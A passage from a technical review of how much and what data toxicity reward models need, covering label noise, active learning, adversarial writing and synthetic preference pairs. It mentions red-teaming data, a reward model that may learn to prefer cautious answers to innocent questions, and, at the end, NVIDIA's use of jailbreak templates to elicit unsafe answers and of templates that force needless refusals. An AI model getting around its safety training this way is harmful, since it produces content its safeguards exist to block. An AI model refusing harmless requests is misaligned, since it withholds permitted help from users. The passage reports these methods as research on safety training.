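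### Why the toy experiment needed so little

The studies disagree less than they seem to from their dataset sizes alone. The next table compares them and includes the Jigsaw experiment by Joselowitz and colleagues as an intermediate case.

| Study | Target | Variety of prompts | What training adjusts | Metric | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues, toy | toxic adjectives | one sentence template | scores for 59 adjectives | precision, Kendall's τ | extra non-toxic text lowered both |
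| Joselowitz and colleagues, Jigsaw | toxicity in comments | 1,500 training sentences | one linear layer | accuracy | no comparison of sizes here |
| Beigi and colleagues | a public reward model's scores | thousands of prompts | a 98-million-parameter network | rank correlation | little gain beyond 50,000 pairs |
| Aouad and colleagues | general quality of answers | 2 to 1,000 prompts | a whole language model | true reward on new prompts | still rising at 300,000 |
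| Liu and colleagues | general preference | over 40 sources | a whole language model | benchmark average | still rising at millions, if curated |

The most important difference is probably how broad a task the reward model has to learn. The toy reward model had to learn which of a few dozen adjectives were toxic, and a few hundred sentences mention each adjective several times. A general reward model has to judge code, medical advice and poems, and a comparison of two poems teaches it little about judging code.

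The fraction q in the scaling law gives a rough idea of how much this matters. In the toy template, every adjective fits every prompt, so q is close to 1, and 500 comparisons allow a gain of up to 3.7s if K is large enough. If only one answer in a thousand suits a given prompt, the same 500 comparisons allow up to 1.2s, and the developer needs 500,000 to reach 3.7s. Real reward models generalise from one text to another, so a broader target requires fewer extra comparisons than this, but it should still require more than a narrow one.

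Liu and colleagues also trained a reward model on a narrow dataset, using only the harmlessness and red-teaming parts of HH-RLHF, in which people try to provoke harmful answers. It scored 51.3% on RewardBench, a broad test where guessing gets about 50%, and 41.9% on a set of ordinary human preferences. It may have learned to prefer cautious answers even when the question is innocent. Wrong labels could also have contributed to the low scores.

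The number of weights trained probably matters too. The error bound of Zhu and colleagues implies that training fewer weights takes fewer pairs, which favours training only a linear layer on a frozen language model. Training the whole model usually takes more data. *SparseRM* (2025) provides evidence that training a small number of parameters can be enough for safety. It describes a reward model with fewer than 1% as many trainable parameters as a conventional one. The version built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the highest accuracy on a red-teaming test among the reward models compared.

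The tests also differ. The toy experiment used the same template for training and testing, so its metrics could not measure any benefit from covering anything else. Aouad and colleagues tested on prompts that were absent from the training data, where broader coverage could help.

Toxicity in online comments lies between the toy template and general preference. A few hundred examples might be enough for common swearwords, while veiled threats and contempt without swearing need examples of their own. A dataset's usefulness then depends less on its total size than on how many examples it has of the rarer kinds of toxicity.

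### Using learning curves to find redundant data

A learning curve shows a model's performance at several dataset sizes. It can flatten because of redundancy, where new examples repeat old ones, or saturation, where the model has learned all it can given its size, the labels and the test. New kinds of examples help with redundancy but not with saturation, so a developer needs to know which one flattened the curve before paying for more labels.

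Comparing two learning curves from the same pool of labelled pairs can do much to answer this question, which a single curve cannot settle. For the first curve, the developer trains on random subsets of, for example, 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 pairs, each containing the one before. For the second, a selection rule such as D-optimal design chooses subsets of the same sizes. All the models should have the same test set and the same number of training steps, so that the effect of more data isn't confused with the effect of longer training, as it was in the scaling-law experiment. Small subsets vary a lot, so each size needs several random draws. The two curves always meet at the end, where both subsets contain the whole pool.

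| Random subsets | Selected subsets | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| improve slowly | reach the full-pool score early | much of the pool is redundant |
| flatten early | flatten equally early | saturation, or a pool in which all the pairs are alike |
| keep improving | improve at the same rate | most pairs add something, or the selection rule does not work |
| keep improving | rise above the full-pool score, then fall | some of the pairs left out are harmful |

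The developer can separate the two explanations in the second row by adding a batch from outside the pool, such as pairs with new prompts or another type of toxicity. If the score rises, the pool was redundant. If it stays flat, trying a larger model or a harder test may show what is limiting the score.

The linear reward model with 1,000 swearing pairs and 10 contempt pairs illustrates when a larger dataset helps. The standard errors below again assume Δ = 0 for every pair.

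| Training set | Swearing pairs | Contempt pairs | Standard error, swearing | Standard error, contempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 100 | 1 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| Selected 10% | 91 | 10 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Full pool | 1,000 | 10 | 0.06 | 0.63 |

The selected tenth is as good as the full pool on contempt and only slightly worse than the random tenth on swearing. If nearly all the test texts contain swearwords, both learning curves will flatten early and performance will appear saturated, even though the model still judges contempt poorly. Each type of toxicity therefore needs its own curve.

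None of the three larger studies plotted both curves. Beigi and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues varied the size of unselected datasets. Liu and colleagues compared curated and uncurated data over eight rounds, but curation changed the labels as well as the selection of data. Qi and colleagues used selected, random and full datasets, but compared selected pairs with random pairs mainly at one size.

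The test would be easy to run on the toy experiment. Joselowitz and colleagues could keep the toxic sentences and the test set fixed, and add either more sentences with the same 31 non-toxic adjectives or the same number of sentences with new non-toxic adjectives. If τ fell only with the repeated adjectives, redundancy would explain the fall. If it fell equally with both, the more likely cause would be the growing class imbalance or the loss function.

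## How much do wrong and weak labels matter?

Bad labels can also flatten a learning curve. They make the number of rows a poor measure of a dataset's size, because a pair with an unreliable label carries less information. If the errors are random, it is easy to calculate how much information is lost.

### What random errors cost

Suppose raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, but a fraction ε of the recorded preferences then flips at random because of slips and inattention. The probability that the record shows o+ as preferred is

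q = ε + (1 − 2ε)·σ(Δ).

A small change in Δ moves q only 1 − 2ε times as far as it moves σ(Δ). Information depends on the square of this movement, divided by the variance of the recorded answer, q(1 − q). The share of the information that survives the flips is therefore

(1 − 2ε)² · σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)) / [q(1 − q)].

For a near-tie, σ(Δ) and q are both about 0.5, so the variances cancel and only (1 − 2ε)² remains. If 20% of the labels are flipped, this factor is 0.36, so 10,000 near-tied pairs are about as informative as 3,600 clean ones. The table gives the number of clean pairs with the same gap that are as informative as 10,000 noisy pairs.

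| Share of flipped labels | Δ = 0 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8,100 | 6,400 | 2,300 |
| 10% | 6,400 | 4,300 | 1,100 |
| 20% | 3,600 | 1,900 | 380 |
| 30% | 1,600 | 740 | 130 |

Random label flips remove far more information from pairs with a wide gap in toxicity than from pairs with a narrow one. With clean labels, the size of a wide gap can be estimated from how often raters pick the worse text. They rarely do, so random flips outnumber those choices and make the size of the gap hard to estimate.

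These figures assume that the developer knows ε and corrects for it. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss doesn't correct for flips, so it fits the gap that would produce q if there were none. With 20% flips, a true gap of 4 is fitted as 1.32, and no fitted gap can exceed log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. The two texts stay in the same order, so AUC may hardly change. But with β = 1, RLHF would multiply the odds of the better answer by 3.7 instead of 55.

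Asking several people about each pair doesn't recover the loss if the number of judgements is fixed. Three votes on each of 3,333 near-tied pairs carry as much information as one vote on each of 10,000 such pairs if the developer keeps every vote, and three-quarters as much if the developer keeps only the majority verdicts. Spreading the votes over more pairs may also cover more kinds of toxicity.

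### Why systematic errors are worse

Random label flips average out as a dataset grows, but a mistake that raters share does not. For example, raters might mistake polite contempt for courtesy and choose the contemptuous text in 70% of the contempt pairs. In the linear reward model with one weight for swearing and one for contempt, the fitted contempt weight would then tend towards log(0.3/0.7) = −0.85, which rewards contempt.

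With 10 such pairs, the standard error is 0.69, so the developer can see that the weight is uncertain. With 1,000 pairs it is 0.07, so the weight looks certain even though it is wrong. A test set labeled by the same raters would make the model look accurate.

The expression (1 − 2ε)² equals 0.16 at both ε = 0.3 and ε = 0.7. A developer who knew that 70% of the contempt labels were backwards could reverse them all, leaving 30% wrong, and learn from them. But the developer couldn't discover this from the labels alone, because a shared mistake looks the same in them as a shared preference.

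### "The safer of two" is not "safe"

Some labels are correct, but for a different question than the one the developer meant to ask. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) checked 92,840 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and the single-turn part of HH-RLHF. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, to classify each answer as safe or unsafe under a policy covering dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment. The researchers kept only the pairs in which the chosen answer was safe and the rejected one unsafe, which left 10,931 pairs.

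The judge classified 82.2% of the chosen answers in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected answers in HH-RLHF as safe. If the filter removed pairs only because of these verdicts, the published totals also imply how often each combination of verdicts occurred.

| Verdicts on the two answers | PKU-SafeRLHF (43,452 pairs) | HH-RLHF (49,388 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen safe, rejected unsafe (kept) | 16.0% | 8.0% |
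| Both unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Chosen unsafe, rejected safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Kumar and colleagues describe the safety labels in PKU-SafeRLHF as "effectively inverted", but by their own judge's verdicts only 0.3% of the pairs are reversed. In most of the others, raters picked the less harmful of two harmful answers. HH-RLHF has a different problem, which is that many raters chose the more helpful answer. In one example, a user asks for a senator's home address, and raters preferred an answer that begins to help over one that refuses.

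When both answers in a pair are harmful, the chosen one is a bad example for a language model trained with DPO, but a reward model can still learn from the comparison, for example between a mild insult and a threat. Dropping such pairs could even hurt RLHF, since if the language model still answers a hostile prompt only with insults, the reward model has to rank those insults by severity. Pairs with two safe answers are better candidates for removal, because the preference between them probably has little to do with toxicity.

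The judge makes mistakes too. Two of the researchers labelled 200 answers from language models without seeing the judge's verdicts, and their labels matched the verdicts on 93%. Of the 14 errors, 13 were unsafe answers that the judge had marked safe. It had marked 100 answers safe in total, so 13% of its "safe" verdicts were wrong. At that rate, about one in eight of the kept pairs would have an unsafe chosen answer, but the 200 answers didn't come from the filtered datasets, so the true rate could be quite different.

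### What training on the filtered pairs achieved

Kumar and colleagues used about 7,400 of the filtered pairs to train three language models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, starting from versions without safety training. On three sets of harmful prompts, the share of harmful answers averaged 85% before training, 23.5% after ordinary DPO, and 9.9% after training in three stages, from easy pairs to hard ones. The same judge filtered the data and scored the results, so any blind spot it has affects both.

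They did not train on the unfiltered pairs, so the experiment doesn't show how much the filter helped. The nearest comparison is with a larger set they built from BeaverTails, another safety dataset with human labels. They paired safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt, up to 50 pairs per prompt, and got 45,175 pairs from only 4,617 prompts.

| Training set | Total pairs | Harmful answers, Llama-3-8B | Harmful answers, Qwen3-8B |
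|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF | 10,931 | 23.6% | 32.9% |
| BeaverTails pairs | 45,175 | 72.2% | 58.5% |

Both rows show ordinary DPO, with one run per model. BeaverTails had four times as many pairs as the filtered set but gave much worse results. Kumar and colleagues suspect that its labels are noisier, and the models ranked only 61% to 63% of held-out BeaverTails pairs correctly, compared with 87% to 90% for the filtered set. Repetition may also be a cause, since BeaverTails has almost ten pairs per prompt. In the staged version, Qwen3-8B gave 24.4% harmful answers after training on half the BeaverTails pairs and 23.2% after training on all of them, so the second half helped very little.

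### Dropping suspect labels

Filtering with a judge requires a written policy and a model that can apply it. SelectiveRM, which Pan and colleagues propose in their paper on optimal transport, needs neither. It assumes that similar texts should have similar labels. Optimal transport matches two sets of points so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. Here one set holds the texts with their recorded labels, and the other holds the same texts with the reward model's current scores. The mismatch between two points is large if their texts have different representations or if the label and the score disagree.

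Ordinary optimal transport matches every point, but SelectiveRM matches only a fraction κ of them. It leaves out the points that match worst, so they have no influence on that training step. Pan and colleagues set κ to one minus the share of wrong labels estimated by Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding label errors.

Cleanlab flagged 1.44% of PKU-SafeRLHF and 38.97% of HH-RLHF. The first figure is far below the 82.2% that Kumar and colleagues found, but they counted chosen answers that break a safety policy, whereas Cleanlab flags labels that seem wrong given the rest of the data. The HH-RLHF figure may overestimate the share of wrong preferences. If Pan and colleagues labelled every chosen answer 1 and every rejected answer 0, a good answer rejected in favour of a better one would look mislabelled.

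SelectiveRM was tested on PKU-SafeRLHF, with the severity ratings converted to labels of 0 or 1 and 20% of the training labels flipped. Ordinary training reached an R² of 0.642 and SelectiveRM reached 0.772, where R² is the share of the variation in the clean test labels that the scores account for. With only 5% of labels flipped, SelectiveRM reached 0.791, so the extra noise lowered its R² by only 0.019.

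### Correcting labels with a small clean set

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, add a few labels that the developer can trust. They keep all the noisy labels and estimate how unreliable each one is. For each text, a small network estimates μ, the chance that a true 1 appears as a 0, and ν, the chance that a true 0 appears as a 1. A recorded label r then becomes

r̂ = (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν).

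CleanRM trains this network by optimal transport, so that the corrected labels match the clean labels of similar texts. It then trains the reward model with a loss that makes the same correction. If ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ are the losses for labels of 1 and 0, a recorded 1 costs

[(1 − ν)·ℓ₁ − μ·ℓ₀] / (1 − μ − ν).

With μ = ν = 0.2, the corrected loss is 1.33ℓ₁ − 0.33ℓ₀ for a recorded 1 and 1.33ℓ₀ − 0.33ℓ₁ for a recorded 0. A text whose true label is 1 has a recorded 1 four times out of five, so its average corrected loss is exactly ℓ₁. The correction removes the bias but can't restore the lost information. Dividing by 1 − 2ε multiplies the variance of the corrected label by 1/(1 − 2ε)², here 2.8, so 10,000 corrected near-ties are still as informative as about 3,600 clean ones.

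The researchers kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the rest. The probability of flipping a text's label depended on the predictions of a reward model trained on clean labels. They also used each reward model to train two language models, and measured the share of safe answers to prompts from the FFT benchmark designed to provoke toxic text. TrainRef is the strongest of the earlier methods they tested.

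| Method | R² on PKU-SafeRLHF | Safe answers, Qwen3-8B | Safe answers, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.652 | 28.7% | 39.9% |
| SelectiveRM | 0.769 | 43.2% | 54.4% |
| TrainRef | 0.771 | 44.3% | 55.9% |
| CleanRM | 0.803 | 51.5% | 58.2% |

When CleanRM used one flip rate for the whole dataset, its R² was only 0.689, so most of the benefit came from estimating noise separately for each text. CleanRM also seems to need few clean labels. In a separate test with flip rates of up to 20%, R² stayed above 0.80 even with a fifth of the clean set, or about 1% of the training data. The main comparison doesn't include a reward model trained on the clean labels alone, which would show how much the noisy 95% of the data contributed.

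The researchers tested both methods by adding artificial noise to labels they treated as true. Real raters also make shared mistakes, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that SelectiveRM may fail when errors look consistent. If most labels on contempt are backwards, SelectiveRM will tend to keep them and discard the correct minority. CleanRM could detect the problem only if the clean set includes contempt. With 10 contempt pairs in the pool, a random 5% sample has a 60% chance of containing none.

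### Agreement between raters as extra information

A label can also be weak because it leaves out how strongly people felt. The usual Bradley–Terry loss treats a narrow majority like a unanimous vote. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use the level of agreement as a sign of the reward gap's size. They sort comparisons into small groups, rank each group from the strongest preference to the weakest, and train the reward model to give stronger preferences wider gaps. For a strong preference with gap Δ₁ and a weaker one with gap Δ₂, the loss is

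−log[exp(Δ₁) / (exp(Δ₁) + exp(Δ₂) + 1)] − log σ(Δ₂).

Gaps of 2 and 1 give a loss of 0.72, and gaps of 1 and 2 give 1.53. The Bradley–Terry loss is 0.44 in both cases because it doesn't account for which gap should be wider. In a group with only one comparison, the two methods are identical.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested this on MultiPref, a dataset of general preferences with four annotators per comparison. Using agreement between annotators raised the score on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points over Bradley–Terry, and matched the Bradley–Terry score with about 30% fewer pairs. Using the annotators' statements that a preference was "slight" or "clear" raised the score by only 0.6 points, which could be chance, and using the time they took to answer did not help.

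The saving is in the number of pairs rather than judgements, because four annotators had to label each pair to measure agreement. A developer who already has several votes per pair should use them all, but the result doesn't show that buying more votes is better than buying more pairs.

### When raters disagree about toxicity

ResponseRank takes disagreement as a sign that two texts are close. For toxicity, disagreement can also mean that readers have different standards. "Get lost, you old goat" is affectionate between two friends and an insult from a stranger, and a rater who sees only the text has to guess. Perspective API defines toxicity by whether a comment is likely to make people leave a discussion, which depends on who is in the discussion.

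Work on noisy labels often treats such differences as mistakes. In the CleanRM paper, Pan and colleagues illustrate noise with two replies, one practical and one comforting. They accept that both are appropriate, but they count a vote for the comforting reply as an error if the "true" preference is for the practical one.

Suppose the 20% of raters who find a remark about a minority insulting are the members of that minority. An ordinary reward model trained on all the votes can learn that the remark is somewhat risky. SelectiveRM with κ = 0.8 could drop those votes because they conflict with the other labels on the same remark, and the model would learn that the remark is harmless. A majority vote has the same effect. Training on the share of votes for each label, as Wulczyn and colleagues did, avoids this.

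Even the share of raters who prefer a text can hide disagreement between groups. If 95% of one group and 5% of an equally large group prefer the same text, the average is 50% and the fitted gap is zero, just as it is when nobody cares either way. A single score can't distinguish these cases, so the developer has to decide whose objections count. Recording which rater gave each label at least lets the developer make that decision later.

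Removing contested examples also removes many of the near-ties that help a reward model place the boundary between toxic and harmless text. If the developer removes contested examples from the test set as well, AUC will probably rise even if the model hasn't improved.

### Telling a hard pair from a wrong one

Failure-aware IRL gives extra weight to pairs that the reward model misranks, while SelectiveRM tends to throw out labels that contradict the model. The two methods can therefore treat the same example in opposite ways, and which is right depends on how likely the label is to be wrong. If the model's gaps are accurate and a fraction ε of labels flip at random, the chance that a misranked pair has a flipped label is

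ε·σ(|Δ|) / [ε·σ(|Δ|) + (1 − ε)·(1 − σ(|Δ|))].

| Reward gap Δ, given the recorded label | 5% flips overall | 20% flips overall |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 13% | 40% |
| −2 | 28% | 65% |
| −4 | 74% | 93% |

When 5% of labels are flipped, most pairs at −2 are still labelled correctly, so dropping them wastes good examples. When 20% are flipped, about two-thirds of the pairs at −2 are labelled wrongly, and giving them extra weight teaches the model mistakes. The same rule can't suit both datasets, and the developer rarely knows the flip rate ε for each type of toxicity.

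The calculation also relies on the model's gaps, which are least reliable for rare kinds of toxicity. A model that has learned to detect only swearing may misrank a correctly labelled contempt pair by a wide margin, and the formula would then flag the correct label as an error. Gao and colleagues' label-flipping test suggested that most of their hardest pairs were not simply mislabelled, but such a test can't identify which individual pairs are.

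Rechecking the misranked pairs, as the curation loop of Liu and colleagues does with language models and human annotators, works for slips, because a second rater is unlikely to make the same one. It doesn't work for mistakes that raters share. If each rater has a 70% chance of choosing the contemptuous text, a majority of three will choose it 78% of the time. Those pairs need different raters or clearer instructions on what counts as contempt.

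## How can informative toxic examples be found or made without labelling everything?

Accurate labels help little if nearly all of them are for harmless text. In a collection where 5% of the texts are toxic, labelling 1,000 at random yields about 50 toxic examples. If a tenth of the toxic texts show contempt without swearing, only about 5 of the 1,000 will be of that kind, and the chance of finding two or fewer is one in eight. Collecting 1,000 toxic texts this way takes about 20,000 labels. A developer can do better by searching the unlabelled texts for likely candidates or by making the missing examples.

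### Active learning

Active learning is a loop in which the current model helps to select the texts that people label next.

1. Annotators label a small starting set, called the seed.
2. The developer trains the model on all the labels so far.
3. The model scores every text in the unlabelled pool.
4. A selection rule picks a batch of texts, annotators label it, and the loop returns to step 2.

The most common rule for choosing texts to label is uncertainty sampling, which picks those with the least certain predicted labels. With two classes, these are the texts with a predicted probability closest to 0.5. This method can fill a batch with near-copies. Diversity sampling instead picks texts that differ from one another, for example by taking a few from each cluster of similar texts, but it can waste labels on texts that are easy to classify.

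Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022), in *Is More Data Better?*, tested the loop on abusive language. They took labelled Wikipedia comments from Wulczyn and colleagues and a set of labelled tweets, hid the labels, and revealed only those for texts the loop selected. From each source they built three pools of 20,000 texts each, with 50%, 10% and 5% abuse. The main model, a pretrained language model with 82 million parameters, started from 20 labelled texts and usually received 50 more per round, up to 2,000.

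The table gives the results for uncertainty sampling. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for abusive texts and the F1 for harmless ones.

| Pool | Macro-F1 with all 20,000 labels | Best macro-F1 with up to 2,000 labels | Labels needed for 90% of the full-data score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 50% abuse | 0.920 | 0.920 | 170 |
| Wikipedia, 10% | 0.859 | 0.866 | 170 |
| Wikipedia, 5% | 0.807 | 0.855 | 220 |
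| Tweets, 50% | 0.939 | 0.938 | 170 |
| Tweets, 10% | 0.904 | 0.902 | 220 |
| Tweets, 5% | 0.844 | 0.856 | 300 |

On the Wikipedia pool with 5% abuse, the model needed about 300 labels to outperform training on all the data, and with about 600 labels, or 3% of the pool, it scored 5 points higher. Harmless comments are so common in this pool that their F1 is about 0.98 either way, so the F1 for abusive comments must have risen from about 0.63 to 0.73. On tweets with the same share of abuse, the gain was only 1 point, and on the other four pools the two scores were less than a point apart.

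Kirk and colleagues attribute the gain to the mix of classes in the labelled set. Random selection kept the proportions of the pool, while uncertainty sampling moved towards an even split. This is expected because, if the model's probabilities are accurate, half of the texts it scores at 0.5 are abusive, however rare abuse is in the pool. With an even split, 600 labels would include 300 abusive comments, compared with 30 with random selection.

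### How much of the gain is real

The 5-point gain probably overstates the benefit. The active-learning score is the best of about 40 rounds on the same test set, which had only 250 abusive comments, so some of it is luck. Kirk and colleagues report that random selection scored 2 to 4 points below active learning on the Wikipedia pools with 5% and 10% abuse. If they compared best scores, random selection scored between 0.815 and 0.835 on the 5% pool, which is also higher than the 0.807 from all 20,000 labels. A random sample has the same share of abuse as the pool, so rebalancing can't explain that part of the gain.

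Some of the remaining improvement may come from the threshold. Training on balanced data instead of data with 5% abuse raises the predicted log-odds of abuse by about 2.9 (log 19) for every text, so more texts cross the 0.5 threshold. This can improve a classifier's F1, but so can lowering the threshold. The shift doesn't help a reward model, because the gaps between scores stay the same. Kirk and colleagues measured F1 rather than AUC, so we can't tell how much the ranking improved.

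Nenno (2024), in *Potentials and Limitations of Active Learning*, found that active learning had a smaller advantage over random selection. It beat random selection on all but one of 12 English and German text datasets, none of them about toxicity, usually by a few points of F1. The largest gain was 0.18, on a small dataset of factual claims, and without that dataset the average gain was about 0.01. Random samples averaging 5.6% of the data came within 0.05 of the F1 achieved with the full data. Nenno concludes that many of the datasets are far too large for their task, which supports using smaller datasets but doesn't show that examples need to be carefully selected.

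Active learning has other drawbacks. Scoring the pool in every round produced up to 4.9 times the carbon emissions of training once on all the data. Larger batches and smaller pools reduced emissions, though smaller pools often reduced accuracy more. Kirk and colleagues note that uncertain texts may also take longer to label and be more distressing to read. Active learning doesn't reduce the labelling needed for the test set, which should be a random sample if it is to represent real text. Kirk and colleagues' test sets had 5,000 labelled texts each, about eight times the 600 training labels used for the best-known result.

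### Toxicity that the loop misses

The loop needs some toxic texts to start from. If 5% of a pool is abusive, 20 texts drawn at random have a 36% chance of including no abuse. When the loop started with 20 random texts, every run on the 5% Wikipedia pool failed, as did a third of the runs on the 10% pool.

Kirk and colleagues used a list of 652 offensive keywords to choose the seed, the first set of texts to be labelled. They took half of the seed from texts in which more than 5% of the words were on the list, and half from the remaining texts. On Wikipedia comments, this keyword rule flags 28% of the abusive texts and 0.5% of the harmless ones. In a pool with 5% abuse, about three-quarters of the flagged comments would be abusive. But the rule misses the other 72% of abusive comments, so the model first learns about abuse mainly from comments with many offensive keywords.

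Uncertainty sampling may not correct this later. Suppose a pool of 20,000 comments has 800 with swearing and 200 with contempt but no swearing. A classifier that has learned to detect only swearing gives the 19,200 comments without swearing, including the 200 contemptuous ones, about a 1% probability of being toxic. Uncertainty sampling skips them because that probability is so low. If the developer also labels 200 random comments, about two will show contempt, and the classifier can start to detect others. Each batch should therefore include some random texts.

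This may also reconcile the results of Kirk and colleagues with Nenno's warning that uncertainty sampling may be a poor choice when one class is rare. Uncertainty sampling can find more examples of a rare class once the model has been trained on a few, but it may never find a kind of toxicity missing from the seed. Kirk and colleagues note that both of their datasets contain mostly explicit abuse. Their models transferred well between Wikipedia and tweets, but this doesn't show that they would detect veiled abuse.

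### Choosing pairs for a reward model

When the examples are preference pairs, uncertainty sampling can select kinds of toxicity the reward model hasn't learned. For example, a model that has learned nothing about contempt gives a contemptuous answer and a polite one similar scores, so the pair counts as uncertain. But two harmless answers also get similar scores. If 5% of answers are toxic and the developer pairs them at random, 90% of pairs contain two harmless answers and only 9.5% contain a toxic answer and a harmless one. Uncertainty sampling could therefore use most of the labels on pairs that don't differ in toxicity.

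A better rule separates pairs that are close to a tie from pairs the model knows too little about. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, use one called information gain. They sample many reward models that are all plausible given the labels so far, and ask each for the probability that a rater prefers the first text. The information gain is

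H(average probability) − average of H(probability),

where H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and 0 at certainty. The table shows two pairs scored by two reward models.

| Pair | Model A | Model B | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two polite answers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| A polite answer and a contemptuous one | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

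Uncertainty sampling would treat these pairs as equally useful, but information gain selects the second because its label would show which of the two models is wrong. Sampling enough plausible models from a large network is difficult. Zhou and Biyik do this with little computation by varying the weights along only a few directions. They tested the method on simulated control tasks, so its value for text is unproven.

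D-optimal design, which did best in Shen and colleagues' comparison of eight selection rules, similarly favours directions that the existing labels cover poorly. Shen and colleagues also let the rules choose pairs of answers to different prompts. This made better use of the labels in most cases, and uncertainty sampling improved the most. Pairing across prompts could be especially useful for toxicity, because a developer with only a few toxic answers could compare each of them with polite answers to many other prompts. However, such pairs also differ in topic.

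Papers from 2026 disagree about how much selection reduces the labelling needed. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, report equal or better results with as little as a sixth of the labelled data that static datasets needed. Their two new selection rules favour pairs with a large predicted gap in quality over near-ties. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares active and random selection, with equal numbers of labels, in online DPO, where the language model being trained writes the candidate answers. It finds random selection hard to beat and attributes this to the rich pool of relevant answers that a strong pretrained model already supplies, which leaves less for selection to add.

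The comparisons use different baselines, either a static dataset or a random choice among fresh answers. Selection should matter more for toxicity than for general quality, because most random pairs of answers differ somewhat in quality but few differ in toxicity. The number of labels needed therefore depends on the pool. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) claims the first guarantee for this problem that accounts for such differences between datasets.

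### Writing texts that fool the model

If the pool has no examples of the kind of toxicity a developer needs, searching it can't help, but people can write examples. In adversarial writing, a writer sees the current model's score and tries to produce a toxic text that the model scores as harmless, or a harmless text that the model scores as toxic. Another person checks the label. The developer then retrains the model, and the writers repeat the process with the new version.

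When writers produce the examples, the number of toxic ones doesn't depend on how rare they are in existing text. A developer can request 1,000 texts, half of them toxic, and ask specifically for contempt or veiled threats. Writers can also find examples that the model confidently misclassifies, which uncertainty sampling misses. For instance, a model that relies on swearwords will score "How brave of you to share your opinion anyway" as harmless because it contains none.

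The second person's check matters because a text can seem to fool the model when the writer's label is wrong. A writer who is paid for each success has a reason to call a borderline text toxic. Writers may also repeat whatever works. If misspelt insults fool the model, the next batch may be mostly misspelt insults, and the dataset will be large but redundant. Since the texts reflect the weaknesses of one model and the habits of a few writers, the test set should still come from real comments or the language model's outputs.

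### Editing a text to reverse its label

An editor can also make a toxic text harmless, or a harmless one toxic, by changing as few words as possible. "Only a moron would sort the list this way" becomes "Only a beginner would sort the list this way", though some readers would still find that condescending. A successful edit gives the developer a minimal pair, two texts that differ only in the words that make one of them toxic.

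These edits can introduce new biases if editors keep making the same changes. If they always remove the insult and add "please", the reward model can't separate the two changes, as with the insults and the name of the religious group, and it may score "Please be quiet, you moron" as highly as "Be quiet". Editing texts in both directions and using several editors would make such patterns less consistent. The developer could also add tied pairs that differ only in "please", as Srivastava and colleagues did for other irrelevant properties.

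Another option is to look for similar pairs among texts that people have already written. Kirk and colleagues suggest contrastive active learning, which searches for similar texts on opposite sides of the model's decision boundary. They think it might keep a model from relying too heavily on particular slurs, swearwords or identities, but they did not test it. Natural pairs would not reflect editors' habits, though they would rarely differ in only one word.

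### Making pairs without writing text

*Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) introduces LENS, a method that generates new preference pairs as lists of numbers. LENS starts from the embedding of each answer, the language model's internal representation of it.

1. A small network called a variational autoencoder learns to compress each embedding into a short code and to rebuild the embedding from it. An extra term in its loss pushes the codes of preferred and rejected answers apart.
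2. LENS adds random noise to the codes, keeps the most plausible results and turns them back into embeddings.
3. It pairs preferred embeddings with rejected ones, both original and synthetic, and trains a small reward model on all the pairs.

The experiments started with 1,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. Each reward model selected the best of 16 answers, and a stronger public reward model scored the selected answers. In the text-based method, a language model wrote new answers and a trained reward model labelled them.

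| Size of training set | New text, whole model trained | LENS | Noise added directly to embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 original pairs | 1.49 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 2 times as many | 1.57 | 1.86 | 1.46 |
| 4 times | 1.78 | 1.94 | 1.32 |
| 8 times | 1.93 | 2.20 | 1.46 |

LENS did better than the text-based method and generated its data in 0.2 hours, compared with 3.6 hours for the text-based method. Adding noise without the autoencoder hardly helped, so the structure of the autoencoder's codes must matter. With only 100 original pairs, LENS improved the result from 0.68 to 0.93. If the two experiments used the same data, this is a third of the improvement from using 1,000 real pairs, which gave 1.43, so real labels still helped much more.

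Tao and colleagues prove that a synthetic pair keeps most of the original reward gap if the noise and the rebuilding error are small. A pair with a wide gap therefore stays in the right order, but a near-tie may be reversed. When the extra term was strong enough to push preferred and rejected codes too far apart, results got worse, probably because the synthetic pairs became too easy.

The method cannot supply a kind of toxicity that the original pairs lack. If 10 of the 1,000 pairs concern contempt, increasing the dataset eightfold gives about 80 contempt pairs, all variations on the same 10. The standard error of the contempt weight, calculated with the usual formula, would be 2.8 times smaller even though nobody had judged any new contemptuous text. The benefit more likely comes from teaching the reward model to give similar embeddings similar scores. People can't check the synthetic pairs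 because there is no text to read. The test measured general preference, so the effect on toxicity is unknown.

### Pairs that discourage needless refusals

Developers also generate pairs as ordinary text and label each answer according to how they made it. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on one of its language models, describes two kinds of safety pair.

For a harmful prompt, NVIDIA pairs a safe preferred answer with an unsafe rejected one. It gets unsafe answers by adding a jailbreak template (text designed to get around a model's safety training) to the prompt, or by sending the prompt unchanged and using a moderation classifier to detect harmful outputs. For a harmless prompt, the preferred answer is an ordinary reply that the classifier has labelled safe, and the rejected answer is a needless refusal, produced with a template that tells the model to refuse.

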